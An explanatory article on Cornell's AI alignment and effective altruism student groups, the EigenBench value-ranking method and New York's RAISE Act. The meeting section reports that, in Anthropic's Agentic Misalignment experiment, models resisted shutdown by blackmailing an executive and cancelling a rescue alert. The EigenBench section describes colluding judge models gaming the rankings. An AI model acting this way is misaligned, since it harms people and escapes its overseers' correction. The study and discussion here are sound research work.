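# Cornell AI Alignment and Cornell Effective Altruism: student AI safety work in Ithaca

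## The two student groups and what they run

Cornell AI Alignment (CAIA) is a student club at Cornell University in Ithaca, New York. It teaches newcomers about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, hosts speakers on the subject and supports students who want to do research on it. Cornell Effective Altruism (Cornell EA), also at Cornell, is a discussion group for people who want to work out how to do the most good, and AI is one of its topics. Neither group describes itself as part of the other. The clearest link between them is Caleb Biddulph, the founding president of Cornell EA, who later gave a talk to CAIA about his alignment research.

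AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people want them to. This is difficult partly because of the values themselves. Cornell Cinema scheduled *2001: A Space Odyssey* for 24 March 2026, with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Shaun Nichols as guests. The programme note, Science on Screen's *2001 A Space Odyssey*, described the values and outcomes that people want from AI as often subjective, nuanced and hard to articulate. Engineers cannot program in values that nobody can write down, so much alignment research looks for indirect ways to teach a system what people want, or to check afterwards what it has learned.

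Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, recommends finding a big, neglected problem and then looking for overlooked solutions that could make a real difference. *Effective Altruism*, a student society's page at Imperial College Union in London, lists malaria, factory farming, pandemics and misaligned AI among the problems the community has worked on. An effective altruism group therefore divides its attention between AI and other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, while an alignment club focuses entirely on AI.

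### Cornell Effective Altruism

According to its three-sentence description of itself, Cornell Effective Altruism meets weekly and usually discusses one topic related to effective altruism. Its examples include population ethics (the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist), AI and career plans. The description is undated, and no founding date is on record. Cornell AI Alignment's event notice *Investigating RL for Interpretability with Caleb Biddulph (MATS, Google Gemini)* lists Biddulph as founding president but gives no year for the role.

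Coleman Snell, a later president, posts as Coleman on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. An older version of his profile, with posts from August 2022 to July 2023, lists him as the sitting president. In a newer version, he writes that he led the group for three years before he turned to AI governance research full time. The group was therefore active around 2022 and 2023, and probably for some time before and after.

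Snell was strongly interested in AI. He hosted *On What Matters*, a long-form interview show about AI risk, and he and another student in Ithaca produced *21st Talks*, a podcast and video channel about existential risk and effective altruism. According to his staff page at the research programme AI:FAR, he also helped found an AI Safety Laboratory at Cornell (LAISR), but the page doesn't say when or describe the lab's work. He does not present any of these as a Cornell EA programme. There is no record of the group running a course or reading group on AI risk, only of AI being one of its weekly discussion topics.

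In an undated EA Forum post, *Hit me up if you go to Cornell University*, Noah, a third-year student who led two groups at the University of Chicago, described Cornell as a university "with no EA presence" and offered to help anyone there start a group. The post may describe a lapse after Snell's presidency or a time before Cornell Effective Altruism existed. Noah could also have overlooked a small group from Chicago. No Cornell EA event from 2025 is on record, so it is unknown whether the group was active that year.

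Cornell had an effective altruism group by September 2026. *College EA Meetups Everywhere Times*, a list of 79 university meetups in 15 countries on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes a Cornell meetup on Saturday 26 September at 5 p.m. in the International Lounge of Willard Straight Hall. The entry names Daniel Lee, Niranjan Nair and Sarvesh Prabhu as contacts, gives a group email address and a Slack link, and includes a request to reply in advance so that there is enough food. It is unclear whether the three revived a dormant club, started again from scratch or took over one that had never stopped. The entry was published as an announcement and doesn't record how many people came.

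### Cornell AI Alignment

Cornell AI Alignment calls itself a community of student technical and policy researchers who work to reduce the risks of advanced AI and improve the course of its development. HAIST, the student AI safety group at Harvard, introduces itself in nearly identical sentences, and both groups call managing these risks one of the most important problems of our time. Student clubs in this field borrow freely from one another, and they also teach similar material.

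CAIA's homepage has no founding date and no list of officers. The notice for a club meeting on 22 October, Cornell AI Alignment's *G-Body Meeting 10/22*, lists two discussion leaders but does not give either a formal office. They are Jonathn Chang, a second-year doctoral student in applied mathematics, and Jinzhou Wu, a sophomore who had already completed the club's introductory fellowship. The year is almost certainly 2025, since the meeting discussed a study from that summer. Wu probably took the fellowship as a first-year student, which would mean that the club was already teaching in 2024–25. How much older the club is remains unknown.

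The introductory fellowship is the club's entry point. A fellowship of this kind is a reading course, not a paid post. Students meet in small groups over several weeks to discuss set texts. CAIA's homepage does not list the length or weekly format of its fellowship, but similar clubs publish theirs. Columbia University's alignment club, CAIAC, runs an eight-week course every semester and every summer. According to CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*, small groups meet weekly over dinner and have no work to do between meetings. MAIA, the equivalent club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks for two hours a week and requires no background in AI.

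CAIA runs an intermediate technical reading group, though its homepage doesn't include a reading list. The club also supports original research by undergraduates and graduate students, and according to its news page, EigenBench, a method for ranking language models by their values, was selected for an oral presentation at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. CAIA also holds workshops and socials, including an ice-skating trip at the end of a semester. At a dinner on 8 October 2025, it invited students to exchange papers, find collaborators and decide on the next month's programme.

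CAIA's policy work is less visible. HAIST and the Columbia club each run a separate introductory course on AI policy. CAIA counts policy researchers among its members but lists no governance reading group. Its main policy event on record is a talk, *The State of State AI Policy, with Henry Josephson*, by an aide to the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The club also invited short talks on policy at an end-of-semester social.

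### The five topics of the fellowship

CAIA says its fellowship covers five topics: neural network interpretability, learning from human feedback, goal misgeneralization, eliciting latent knowledge, and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. HAIST lists the same five in the same order. Several projects at Math+AI @ Cornell, a university research laboratory separate from the club, are local examples of work on such topics.

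Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Training automatically adjusts the very large set of numbers that make up a network, so nobody writes down the procedure it follows, and nobody can simply read it off the numbers. In one of the laboratory's spring 2026 projects, with Chang as a mentor, students try to match a simple causal model to the computations inside a network. For example, a researcher might guess that a network that answers whether *a* + *b* is greater than *c* first computes the sum and then compares it with *c*. To test this, the researcher finds the internal activity that seems to represent the sum, runs the network on 2 + 3 against 6, and replaces that activity with the corresponding activity from a run on 5 + 4. If the guess is right, the answer should change from no to yes, because the network is now comparing 9 with 6. If the answer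 doesn't change, either the guess was wrong or the researcher picked the wrong part of the network.

Learning from human feedback is a way round the problem of values that nobody can write down. People look at two answers from a language model and choose the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score *r*. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

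P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so a one-point lead in score corresponds to a preference about 73 per cent of the time, and equal scores to an even split. Training sets the scores so that the choices people really made come out as likely as possible. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. The weak point is that the score only stands in for what people want. Another project at the Cornell laboratory uses software that recognises facial emotions to train a reward model, and it is easy to see how such a signal could go wrong: flattery makes people smile too. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, the syllabus of the MIT course, accordingly puts human feedback in the same unit as "specification gaming", in which a system meets the letter of its objective and misses the point.

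In goal misgeneralization, a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is exactly right. The laboratory's project on measuring AI motivations starts from an agent that earns a reward for collecting coins in a game. If the coin is at the far right of every training level, an agent that has learned to get the coin will behave identically to one that has learned to run right, and further training on those levels won't separate them. The difference shows as soon as the coin is moved to the left. The Cornell students look for definitions of motivation that don't require access to the agent's internals. They ask for the smallest change to the environment that would alter the agent's behaviour, and the smallest change to its training that would have done so. The difficulty for safety is that developers have to think of the change in environment that would reveal a wrong goal before the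 system encounters it in the real world.

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report information that it represents internally but may leave out of its answers. In the standard example, from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, an AI system runs the defences of a vault containing a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the image correctly, the system may have to represent the theft internally, but the people watching the screen still see a diamond. Suppose they train the system to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" and mark its answers by what they can see. A system that answers truthfully will get the same marks as one that reports whatever the viewers would believe when the viewers are right, and lower marks when they are wrong. Interpretability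 might help, if researchers could find the system's internal representation of the theft directly.

The fellowship's last topic is evaluating dangerous capabilities, which means working out what harm a model could do, whatever its goals. Eliot Jones, head of offensive security at the company Gray Swan AI, spoke to the club about the hacking abilities of AI agents. In his abstract, in Cornell AI Alignment's *Measuring and Mitigating Agent Cybersecurity Risks, with Eliot Jones (Gray Swan AI)*, he starts by noting that leading models were then doing poorly on the standard cybersecurity tests, which suggested that they were not yet dangerous. But those tests measured language models rather than agents, which have tools and the chance to try again. Retries alone can matter a lot, because a model that breaks into a system on one attempt in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of at least one success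 in twenty attempts, if the attempts are independent. A low score is reassuring only when the test resembles the attack that people fear, and Jones also asked more broadly whether the tests track the danger itself or only something correlated with it.

### What happens at a meeting

The meeting that Chang and Wu led on 22 October best shows what an ordinary session is like. The reading was Agentic Misalignment, an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the club's summary, Claude and other models tried to avoid being shut down by blackmailing a company executive in one setting and locking the executive in a room with lethal oxygen levels and temperature in another.

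The summary leaves out that the company and the executive were fictional. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic gave a model control of a company's e-mail and an ordinary business goal. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. The researchers then observed what the model did. The club's account of the lethal scenario is also slightly inaccurate. The executive was already trapped in a server room, not locked in by the models, and many of the models canceled the alert that would have brought rescuers.

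CAIA recommended Anthropic's study to its members as "a compelling introduction to AI safety challenges". In the study, models with safety training took a harmful option when the situation made it useful. The result is a good one to argue over because nobody had told the models to do harm. Sceptics can object that Anthropic built the scenarios so that a harmful act was the obvious way for a model to protect its position. They are right that such a test cannot show how often anything similar would happen in a real office, but their objection does less to weaken the narrower finding that the models chose harm when it was useful.

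The club takes registrations through Luma, an event website that shows a head count for each listing. The table lists six of the club's events. Those without a date on Luma are not in chronological order.

| Date | Subject | Luma count |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Dinner social | 15 |
| 22 October, almost certainly 2025 | Discussion of Agentic Misalignment | 18 |
| Not shown | Caleb Biddulph on reinforcement learning for interpretability | 18 |
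| Not shown | Eliot Jones on the cybersecurity risks of AI agents | 22 |
| Not shown | Henry Josephson on state AI policy | 21 |
| Spring 2026 | Open house | 9 |

The open house drew the fewest people, although it was meant for recruiting. The club presented its plans for the semester there, including introductory fellowships, reading groups and research opportunities. Free dinner does not seem to explain the higher turnout at the other events. Five of the six events were advertised with a meal, and the one that wasn't, the October discussion, drew as many people as Biddulph's talk.

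These counts are a weak measure of membership. Luma appears to count registrations rather than attendance. The notice for a later party, Cornell AI Alignment's *CAIA end-of-semester social!*, shows "1 Going" while registration is still open, and past events show the same kind of figure with the word "Went". The counts may therefore include people who registered but stayed home, and miss people who came without registering. The six events total 103, but regulars may appear in several of them, so the number of different people could be anything from 22 to 103. Students who attend only the fellowship or the technical reading group may not appear on Luma.

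A club's apparent size depends heavily on what is counted. MAIA, for example, reports more than 300 active members and more than 1,300 people in its Slack workspace. Cornell's directory of student organisations lists 67 members and six officers for the Cornell AI Strategy Club, a separate group that teaches students of all majors about AI. No comparable figure for CAIA was found.

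## EigenBench, a Cornell method for ranking language models by values

EigenBench, a paper featured on the Cornell AI Alignment Club's homepage, presents a method for ranking language models by how well their answers fit a written set of values. Its five authors, all at Cornell, are Jonathn Chang, Leonhard Piff, Suvadip Sana, Jasmine X. Li and the mathematician Lionel Levine. Chang, who helped lead the club's October discussion, is the only author with a documented tie to it. The homepage doesn't list which authors are members, and no source identifies Levine as the club's adviser. EigenBench acknowledges partial funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Good Ventures, a foundation, lists an Open Philanthropy grant of $342,645 to Cornell for Levine's research on AI alignment and safety.

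Most tests of language models have an answer key, but there is none for kindness. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) point out in *EigenBench* that what one person calls kind another may call fawning. Their method has the models judge one another and gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. The idea comes from a blog post on "eigenmorality" by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was inspired by the mathematics of ranking web pages, in which a page is important if important pages link to it.

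### From a constitution to a score

The method starts with a constitution, a list of criteria that describes a value system. The one for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, including compassion, respect for the dignity of all beings, and sincere caring. The researchers also wrote constitutions for conservatism, based on ten principles of the American writer Russell Kirk, and for deep ecology, the philosophy that all living things have inherent worth.

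Next, two models answer the same question, usually one from Reddit's AskReddit forum, and a third model compares the answers. In an example from the conference slides of Chang, Piff and colleagues, the question was how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 answered with a joke about people tripping over their own shoelaces on the way to the apocalypse, while Grok 4 wrote about the stars and said that extinction wasn't inevitable. Claude 4 Sonnet, the judge, rated Grok's answer more compassionate.

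The models answer without seeing the constitution, and the judge compares their answers without seeing which model wrote each one. The judge first writes a reflection on each answer and then picks one or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the answers in both orders, and if its choice changes with the order, the researchers record a tie. GPT 4.1 Nano chose whichever answer came first in 42 per cent of these double comparisons, and in 24 per cent when it wrote reflections beforehand.

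The researchers turn these choices into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, which reward models are also based on. In place of the score *r*, each model has a positive strength s = e^r, and model *j* beats model *k* with probability s_j / (s_j + s_k). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also uses this formula, but to rank a given model's preferences, not the models themselves.

Ties need an extra term. For a judge *i*, the final paper gives

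P(j wins) = s_ij / Z

P(k wins) = s_ik / Z

P(tie) = λ_i √(s_ij s_ik) / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators and λ_i measures how readily the judge declares a tie. With strengths of 5 and 3 and λ = 1, the probabilities are about 42, 25 and 33 per cent. An appendix to the paper has a different tie term, which changes with the order in which the two models are listed and looks like a misprint. Levine (2026), in *Measuring AI Values*, a set of lecture slides, uses the simpler formula without ties.

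Each strength s_ij has two subscripts because judges can interpret the same constitution differently. Each model has a "disposition", a short list of numbers *v* describing how its answers come across, and a "judge lens", a list *u* describing what it pays attention to as a judge. Multiplying the matching entries of judge *i*'s lens and model *j*'s disposition and adding the products gives the logarithm of s_ij. The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku playing 20 historical figures. The Martin Luther King persona came out as the kindest, and Lenin and Nietzsche as the least kind. The judge lenses ranged from secular figures such as Richard Feynman to Pope Francis.

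From the strengths, the researchers build a trust matrix T, in which row *i* shows how judge *i* divides its trust among all the models:

T_ij = (s_ij + ½ λ_i Σ_(k≠j) √(s_ij s_ik)) / (the same expression added up over all models)

Each tie counts half for each model. If a judge gives three models strengths of 5, 3 and 2 and never declares a tie, its row is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With λ = 1, the row becomes (0.437, 0.316, 0.247), because ties even out the shares.

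The last step is to find scores *t* that satisfy t = tT, so that each model's score is the average trust it receives, weighted by the judges' own scores. The scores depend on one another, but the equation has exactly one solution whose entries add up to 1. EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm for rating computers in peer-to-peer networks, finds it by starting with equal weights and recalculating until the scores stop changing. Chang and colleagues also describe the result as a rotating judgeship, in which each judge hands the role to the model whose answer it rates best and a model's score is the share of the time it spends as judge.

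### A worked example

Suppose that three models, A, B and C, have judged one another, with the trust shown here.

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Plain average | 0.400 | 0.333 | 0.267 |
| Consensus score | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The third column gives t_C = 0.2 t_A + 0.2 t_B + 0.4 t_C. The scores add to 1, so t_A + t_B = 1 − t_C, and therefore t_C = 0.25. The second column gives t_B = 1/3 in the same way, so t_A = 5/12, or about 0.417.

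C scores lower in the consensus than in the plain average because it gives itself 0.4, twice what A or B gives it, and the consensus puts less weight on C's judgments. Their weight falls from a third to a quarter, and the difference of 0.083 goes to A's judgments, which now have a weight of 0.417. This shift raises A's score by 0.083 × (0.5 − 0.3), or 0.017, and lowers C's by the same amount. B's score doesn't change because A and C assign it equal trust.

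To make the scores easier to read, the researchers convert them to the scale used for chess ratings, with Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t_j) for N models. A model with an average score gets 1500, and a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times its score. Here A gets 1539, B 1500 and C 1450.

### The rankings and how steady they are

The main experiment covered eight models from 2025, with about 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios for each constitution.

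| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 |

Kimi K2 came first for deep ecology and last for conservatism, and Grok 4 did the reverse. If the judges had only rewarded good writing, the three columns would be much more alike. The scores also differ from the models' ratings of themselves. Grok 4 rated itself full marks for kindness and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated itself lowest of the eight and came third.

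The wording of the constitution mattered little. Five models each wrote a version of the conservatism constitution, and no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points across the five versions. The choice of questions mattered more. When the researchers replaced the Reddit questions with prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot, Grok 4 rose from fourth to second among five models on kindness, GPT 4.1 fell from third to last, and Gemini stayed first. A ranking therefore depends on the kind of conversation tested, and a company that wants to use one should test models on questions like those its users ask.

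A larger run ranked 37 models on kindness. It used 140,000 comparisons over 2,000 scenarios, according to the paper. Levine's slides list 30,000 comparisons over 1,000 scenarios, which are the figures for the eight-model experiment.

Two further tests concern character. In one, five language models each took on five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variance in the kindness scores and the underlying model for 21 per cent. Levine takes the 21 per cent as a sign that character persists under different prompts. The result does suggest this, but the exact split depends on which personas were used. A cruel persona would presumably have raised the persona's share. The 79 per cent also includes any differences in how the models responded to the same persona.

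The other test used a small Llama model that another team had fine-tuned on a "loving" constitution. The original scored 1426 and the fine-tuned version 1573, raising its share of the total trust from about 11 to 25 per cent. Putting the constitution in the original model's prompt worked just as well, with a score of 1579. The test included only six models, and three were versions of this Llama, so some of the gain could come from those versions rating answers like their own more highly.

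### Science questions and human judges

The researchers tested whether peer judgment works on questions with correct answers, using GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered the questions and then judged one another's answers without a key. The resulting ranking had a Kendall tau of 0.77 with the models' ranking by accuracy, where 1 would mean that the two rankings ordered every pair of models the same way. They disagreed on 12 of the 105 pairs, and a random ranking would come at least that close about once in 200,000 tries.

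Beating chance is easy, though, when the models' real scores range from 31 to 84 per cent. The method placed the four weakest models exactly right but was less accurate near the top, where Kimi K2 was third by real score and eighth in the judges' ranking. Judges that make the same mistakes will agree on a wrong answer, and the method cannot correct them.

This is a greater worry for kindness. Language models learn from similar text and often from similar feedback, so they may all favour warm phrasing that people would find hollow. To test this, the researchers asked seven people, some of them authors, to compare the eight models' answers on about 50 scenarios each. The conference slides describe all seven as volunteers. The researchers calculated how each person and each model would divide its trust, and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences. The average distance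 was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. At that distance, one judge would have to move about 16 per cent of its trust to match the other.

The average distance between people is too low because the paper's formula includes each person's zero distance from themselves. Without those zeros it is about 0.366, so people differed more from one another than from the models. This seems to favour the models, though it may only reflect noise in the human figures, since each person supplied only about 400 judgments. The people also disagreed so much that their judge lenses nearly cancelled out when averaged. A model could therefore agree with people as well as they agree with one another and still agree with them very little.

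As a partial remedy, Chang and colleagues propose mixing human judgments into the scores. A person would then sometimes choose the next judge in the rotating judgeship. In the paper, this is an optional variant that the researchers tried with two people and six models, though Levine's slides describe the consensus as grounded in human judges.

### Do kinder models judge kindness better?

EigenBench weights judges on the assumption that a model which embodies a value better also recognises it better in others. Chang and colleagues concede that this probably depends on the value. They expect it to hold for kindness but not necessarily for plain speaking. Among people, a generous person may notice generosity that others miss, but a con artist can be an excellent judge of sincerity.

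The paper doesn't directly test the assumption. The GPQA result can't serve as a test, because in science being able to answer a question is almost the same as being able to judge an answer. The weights in that experiment were also nearly equal, between 0.048 and 0.076 with an average of 0.067, so a plain average of the judges might have done about as well. The paper doesn't report how a plain average performed. A better test would be whether the models that score highest for kindness also agree best with human judges, but the paper gives only the average over all eight models.

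Weighting can also do harm if some of the judges cheat. The researchers tested this by adding up to five "greenbeards" to three honest models. Greenbeards were models instructed to put the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer any answer that contained it. Levine's slides present the result as resistance to gaming, because EigenTrust gives less weight to models that disagree with the consensus. The paper's more cautious account is the better guide. The greenbeards' own scores rose quickly as their number grew. The honest models' scores held steady only after the researchers rescaled them as a separate group, so only their standing relative to one another stayed the same. The greenbeards also sometimes failed to follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that greenbeards that followed them more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

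Colluding models may not need a majority. Suppose two of five models collude, each giving 90 per cent of its trust to the pair, while the three honest judges trust all five equally. The colluders deserve 40 per cent of the total trust. A plain average would give them 60 per cent, but the consensus gives them 80 per cent because their votes count for more as their score rises.

### Behaviour and values

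Even an ideal panel of judges sees only what the models write. Levine acknowledges in his slides that EigenBench measures behaviour, while values are internal. A model that gives a grieving user a comforting falsehood may care more about comfort than truth, or it may believe the falsehood. In his survey of the field, *Math for AI safety* (2026), Levine explains why more data of the same kind won't settle such cases. If researchers know an agent's goal and can watch it adapt to many changes in its surroundings, they can work out what it believes about cause and effect. But without further assumptions, they can't work out both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two lead to the same actions.

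Measured values also don't reliably predict what a model will do next. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a separate study with a different measure, found that its value rankings predicted models' behaviour in new situations only some of the time, even where safety wasn't at stake. EigenBench is designed to measure average behaviour, and a model that is kind in nearly every answer to a Reddit question could still blackmail an executive in the kind of scenario that CAIA discussed in October. The EigenBench paper describes both kinds of testing as important but says that researchers have neglected the average case, which it predicts will matter most when many AI agents deal with one another.

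A more practical limit is the number of model calls. Each comparison takes five: two for answers, two for reflections and one for the verdict. The researchers hope to have judges rate answers directly instead of in pairs, so that the number of calls would grow with the square of the number of models rather than the cube. They also plan a public website, ValueArena, where visitors can compare answers and see which model shares their values.

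### Levine's case for measuring values

In his slides, Levine gives reasons for this work that go well beyond the paper. He argues that AI companies have retreated from the question of whose values an AI should have, and aim instead for "intent alignment", AI that does what its developers intend. He doubts this can last, because he doesn't think a weaker mind can control a uniformly stronger one forever. If it did last, he fears it would concentrate power in the hands of whoever gives the orders. He would rather have AI that cares about people, and gives the example of babies, who control nobody but thrive because adults value their welfare.

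The example shows that the weak can do well without control, but it does not show that engineers could produce such care on purpose. Parental care took a very long time to evolve, and some parents lack it. If developers gave up control and got the values slightly wrong, they might have no chance to correct them. They would also be relying on measurements that Levine himself says reveal values only imperfectly.

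Levine's first choice is not to build superhuman AI. He proposes treaties, monitoring of computing power and regulation, which he considers difficult but easier than alignment. He wants to measure values even if this succeeds, because people will still use increasingly capable systems and need to know what those systems value. That need will be far more urgent if it fails. In his September 2026 survey, he writes more tentatively that restraint "may be" the safest path until there is a sound science of AI, and notes that a bill to ban superintelligence was already before the UK House of Commons.

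## Student campaigning for New York's AI safety law

The known political work by Cornell students concerns New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, a far milder measure than a ban on superintelligence. The act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025. Cornell AI Alignment announced the signing on its homepage and said it "helped canvass support for the bill".

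No other record of the canvassing was found. The announcement gives no dates, places or number of participants, and does not specify whether the students knocked on doors, phoned voters or collected signatures. Even the season would help show who was worth persuading, because the bill's fate depended on the legislature until June 2025 and on Hochul after that.

The club also had a direct connection to the bill's author, Assemblymember Alex Bores, through his legislative aide Henry Josephson. Josephson had recently graduated from the University of Chicago and had interned with Google DeepMind's team on the governance of advanced AI. According to Cornell AI Alignment's event notice, he would draw on his work on the RAISE Act to describe state-level AI policy, explain how to get a job in the field, and discuss what technical people often get wrong about policy. The notice is undated and doesn't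 mention canvassing, so it is unclear whether Josephson was involved in the club's campaign.

### The bill that the legislature passed

Bores graduated from Cornell in 2013 and worked as a software engineer before entering politics. He told the news site Transformer that AI companies had failed to keep the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In the site's article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, he argued that companies with profit targets or money to raise have a strong incentive to take shortcuts on safety. A law would hold them all to the same minimum standard.

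The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train "frontier models". A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost over $100 million in computing. A smaller model trained on the output of a frontier model also counted if the computing cost more than $5 million.

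Before releasing such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, publish it with any necessary redactions, and put safeguards in place. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The strictest rule banned releasing any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

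Suppose a company's tests showed that its model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that the model's safeguards were easy to get around. Under the June text, the company probably could not have released the model in New York, even if its own policy allowed it.

### What the governor changed

Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will later pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cited sources who had seen her proposal and said she had crossed out the original text and replaced it with text nearly identical to SB 53, a California law from earlier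 in 2025.

She therefore signed the June text in December as part of a deal to replace it. The law firm Wiley Rein gives the later dates in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Legislators introduced the replacement on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
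|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Published, with redactions | Published, with redactions |
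| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final text published by the New York State Senate replaces the ban, which depended on what the state considered unreasonable, with a requirement that large developers follow their own safety plans. In the virus example, a company would break the law by going ahead with the release if its plan ruled it out. If its plan tolerated the risk, the company could go ahead, provided that it described its assessment and safeguards honestly. It is hard to judge how much protection this change removed, because the ban had never been enforced. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society had told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney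 general read the word "reasonable".

The change from spending to revenue also exempts some developers from needing a safety plan. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without yet earning revenue. Under the final version, a company like that must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report serious incidents. The fines apply only to large developers, for whom a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

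The June text required a report if hackers stole a model and the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. In the final version, theft counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The final definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, so the blackmail in the Anthropic experiment that CAIA discussed in October would not qualify.

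Hochul's version is stricter in other ways. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of the risks from models they use internally. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, write further rules and charge developers for its costs. Companies must also register with this office, and the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to do so.

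The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but unlike California's law does not protect whistleblowers. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the differences minor but meaningful, and consider the laws' similarity more important.

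Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill with Bores, still called it "an enormous win" in the New York State Senate's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The press release and CAIA's announcement both describe the law as "nation-leading", but CAIA's announcement leaves out the governor's changes. The club may have canvassed for the June text, in which case it got much less than it asked for.

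### The AI Alliance and Cornell's membership

The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, universities and other organisations that promotes open AI development, opposed the bill from the start. Its main concern was open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In a letter to legislative leaders on 10 June 2025, the AI Alliance (2025) argued that developers of such models can't foresee or control what others do with them. It predicted that the bill would effectively ban large open models in New York, and that start-ups would have to pay for models they could otherwise get free, or use worse ones.

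The Alliance also exaggerated when it claimed that the bill would make developers liable for harm they couldn't prevent. Under the June text, harm done by someone else counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The Alliance had a better point when it called these tests unclear and untried. Users can often strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so a developer would have had to guess how much prevention a court would expect. A supporter could answer that caution before release matters more for open models because nobody can recall them afterward.

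The Alliance also objected to the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model below the threshold may be as dangerous as one above it. The June bill partly addressed this by including smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. The final law keeps the threshold but not this clause, so the objection is stronger against the law than it was against the bill.

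Neither sponsor is on record answering the letter point by point. When the bill passed the Senate on 12 June, Gounardes (2025) compared it to requiring seat belts and airbags in cars. Bores complained in October that some of the loudest opponents, particularly Californian venture capital groups, had chosen not to suggest changes, although he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies. Both sponsors argue for regulating AI companies in general, but their replies do little to settle the dispute about open models.

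On 23 November the Alliance began running advertisements warning that the bill would "stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, reported that the Alliance had probably spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on the advertisements, which may have reached more than two million people on Meta's platforms. Field found Cornell University among the Alliance's listed members, along with New York University, Dartmouth and several others.

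Field asked the universities whether they knew they had "inadvertently" been part of the campaign, and Cornell did not respond. Cornell's membership is not evidence that anyone at the university approved, paid for or knew about the advertisements. Both versions of the bill exempt academic research at universities like Cornell, so it did not need the bill to fail to protect its own work. Field's article is accurate about the lost ban and the lower fines, but it is wrong that Hochul gave companies more time to disclose incidents, because the final law keeps the 72-hour deadline.

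### Did the canvassing make a difference?

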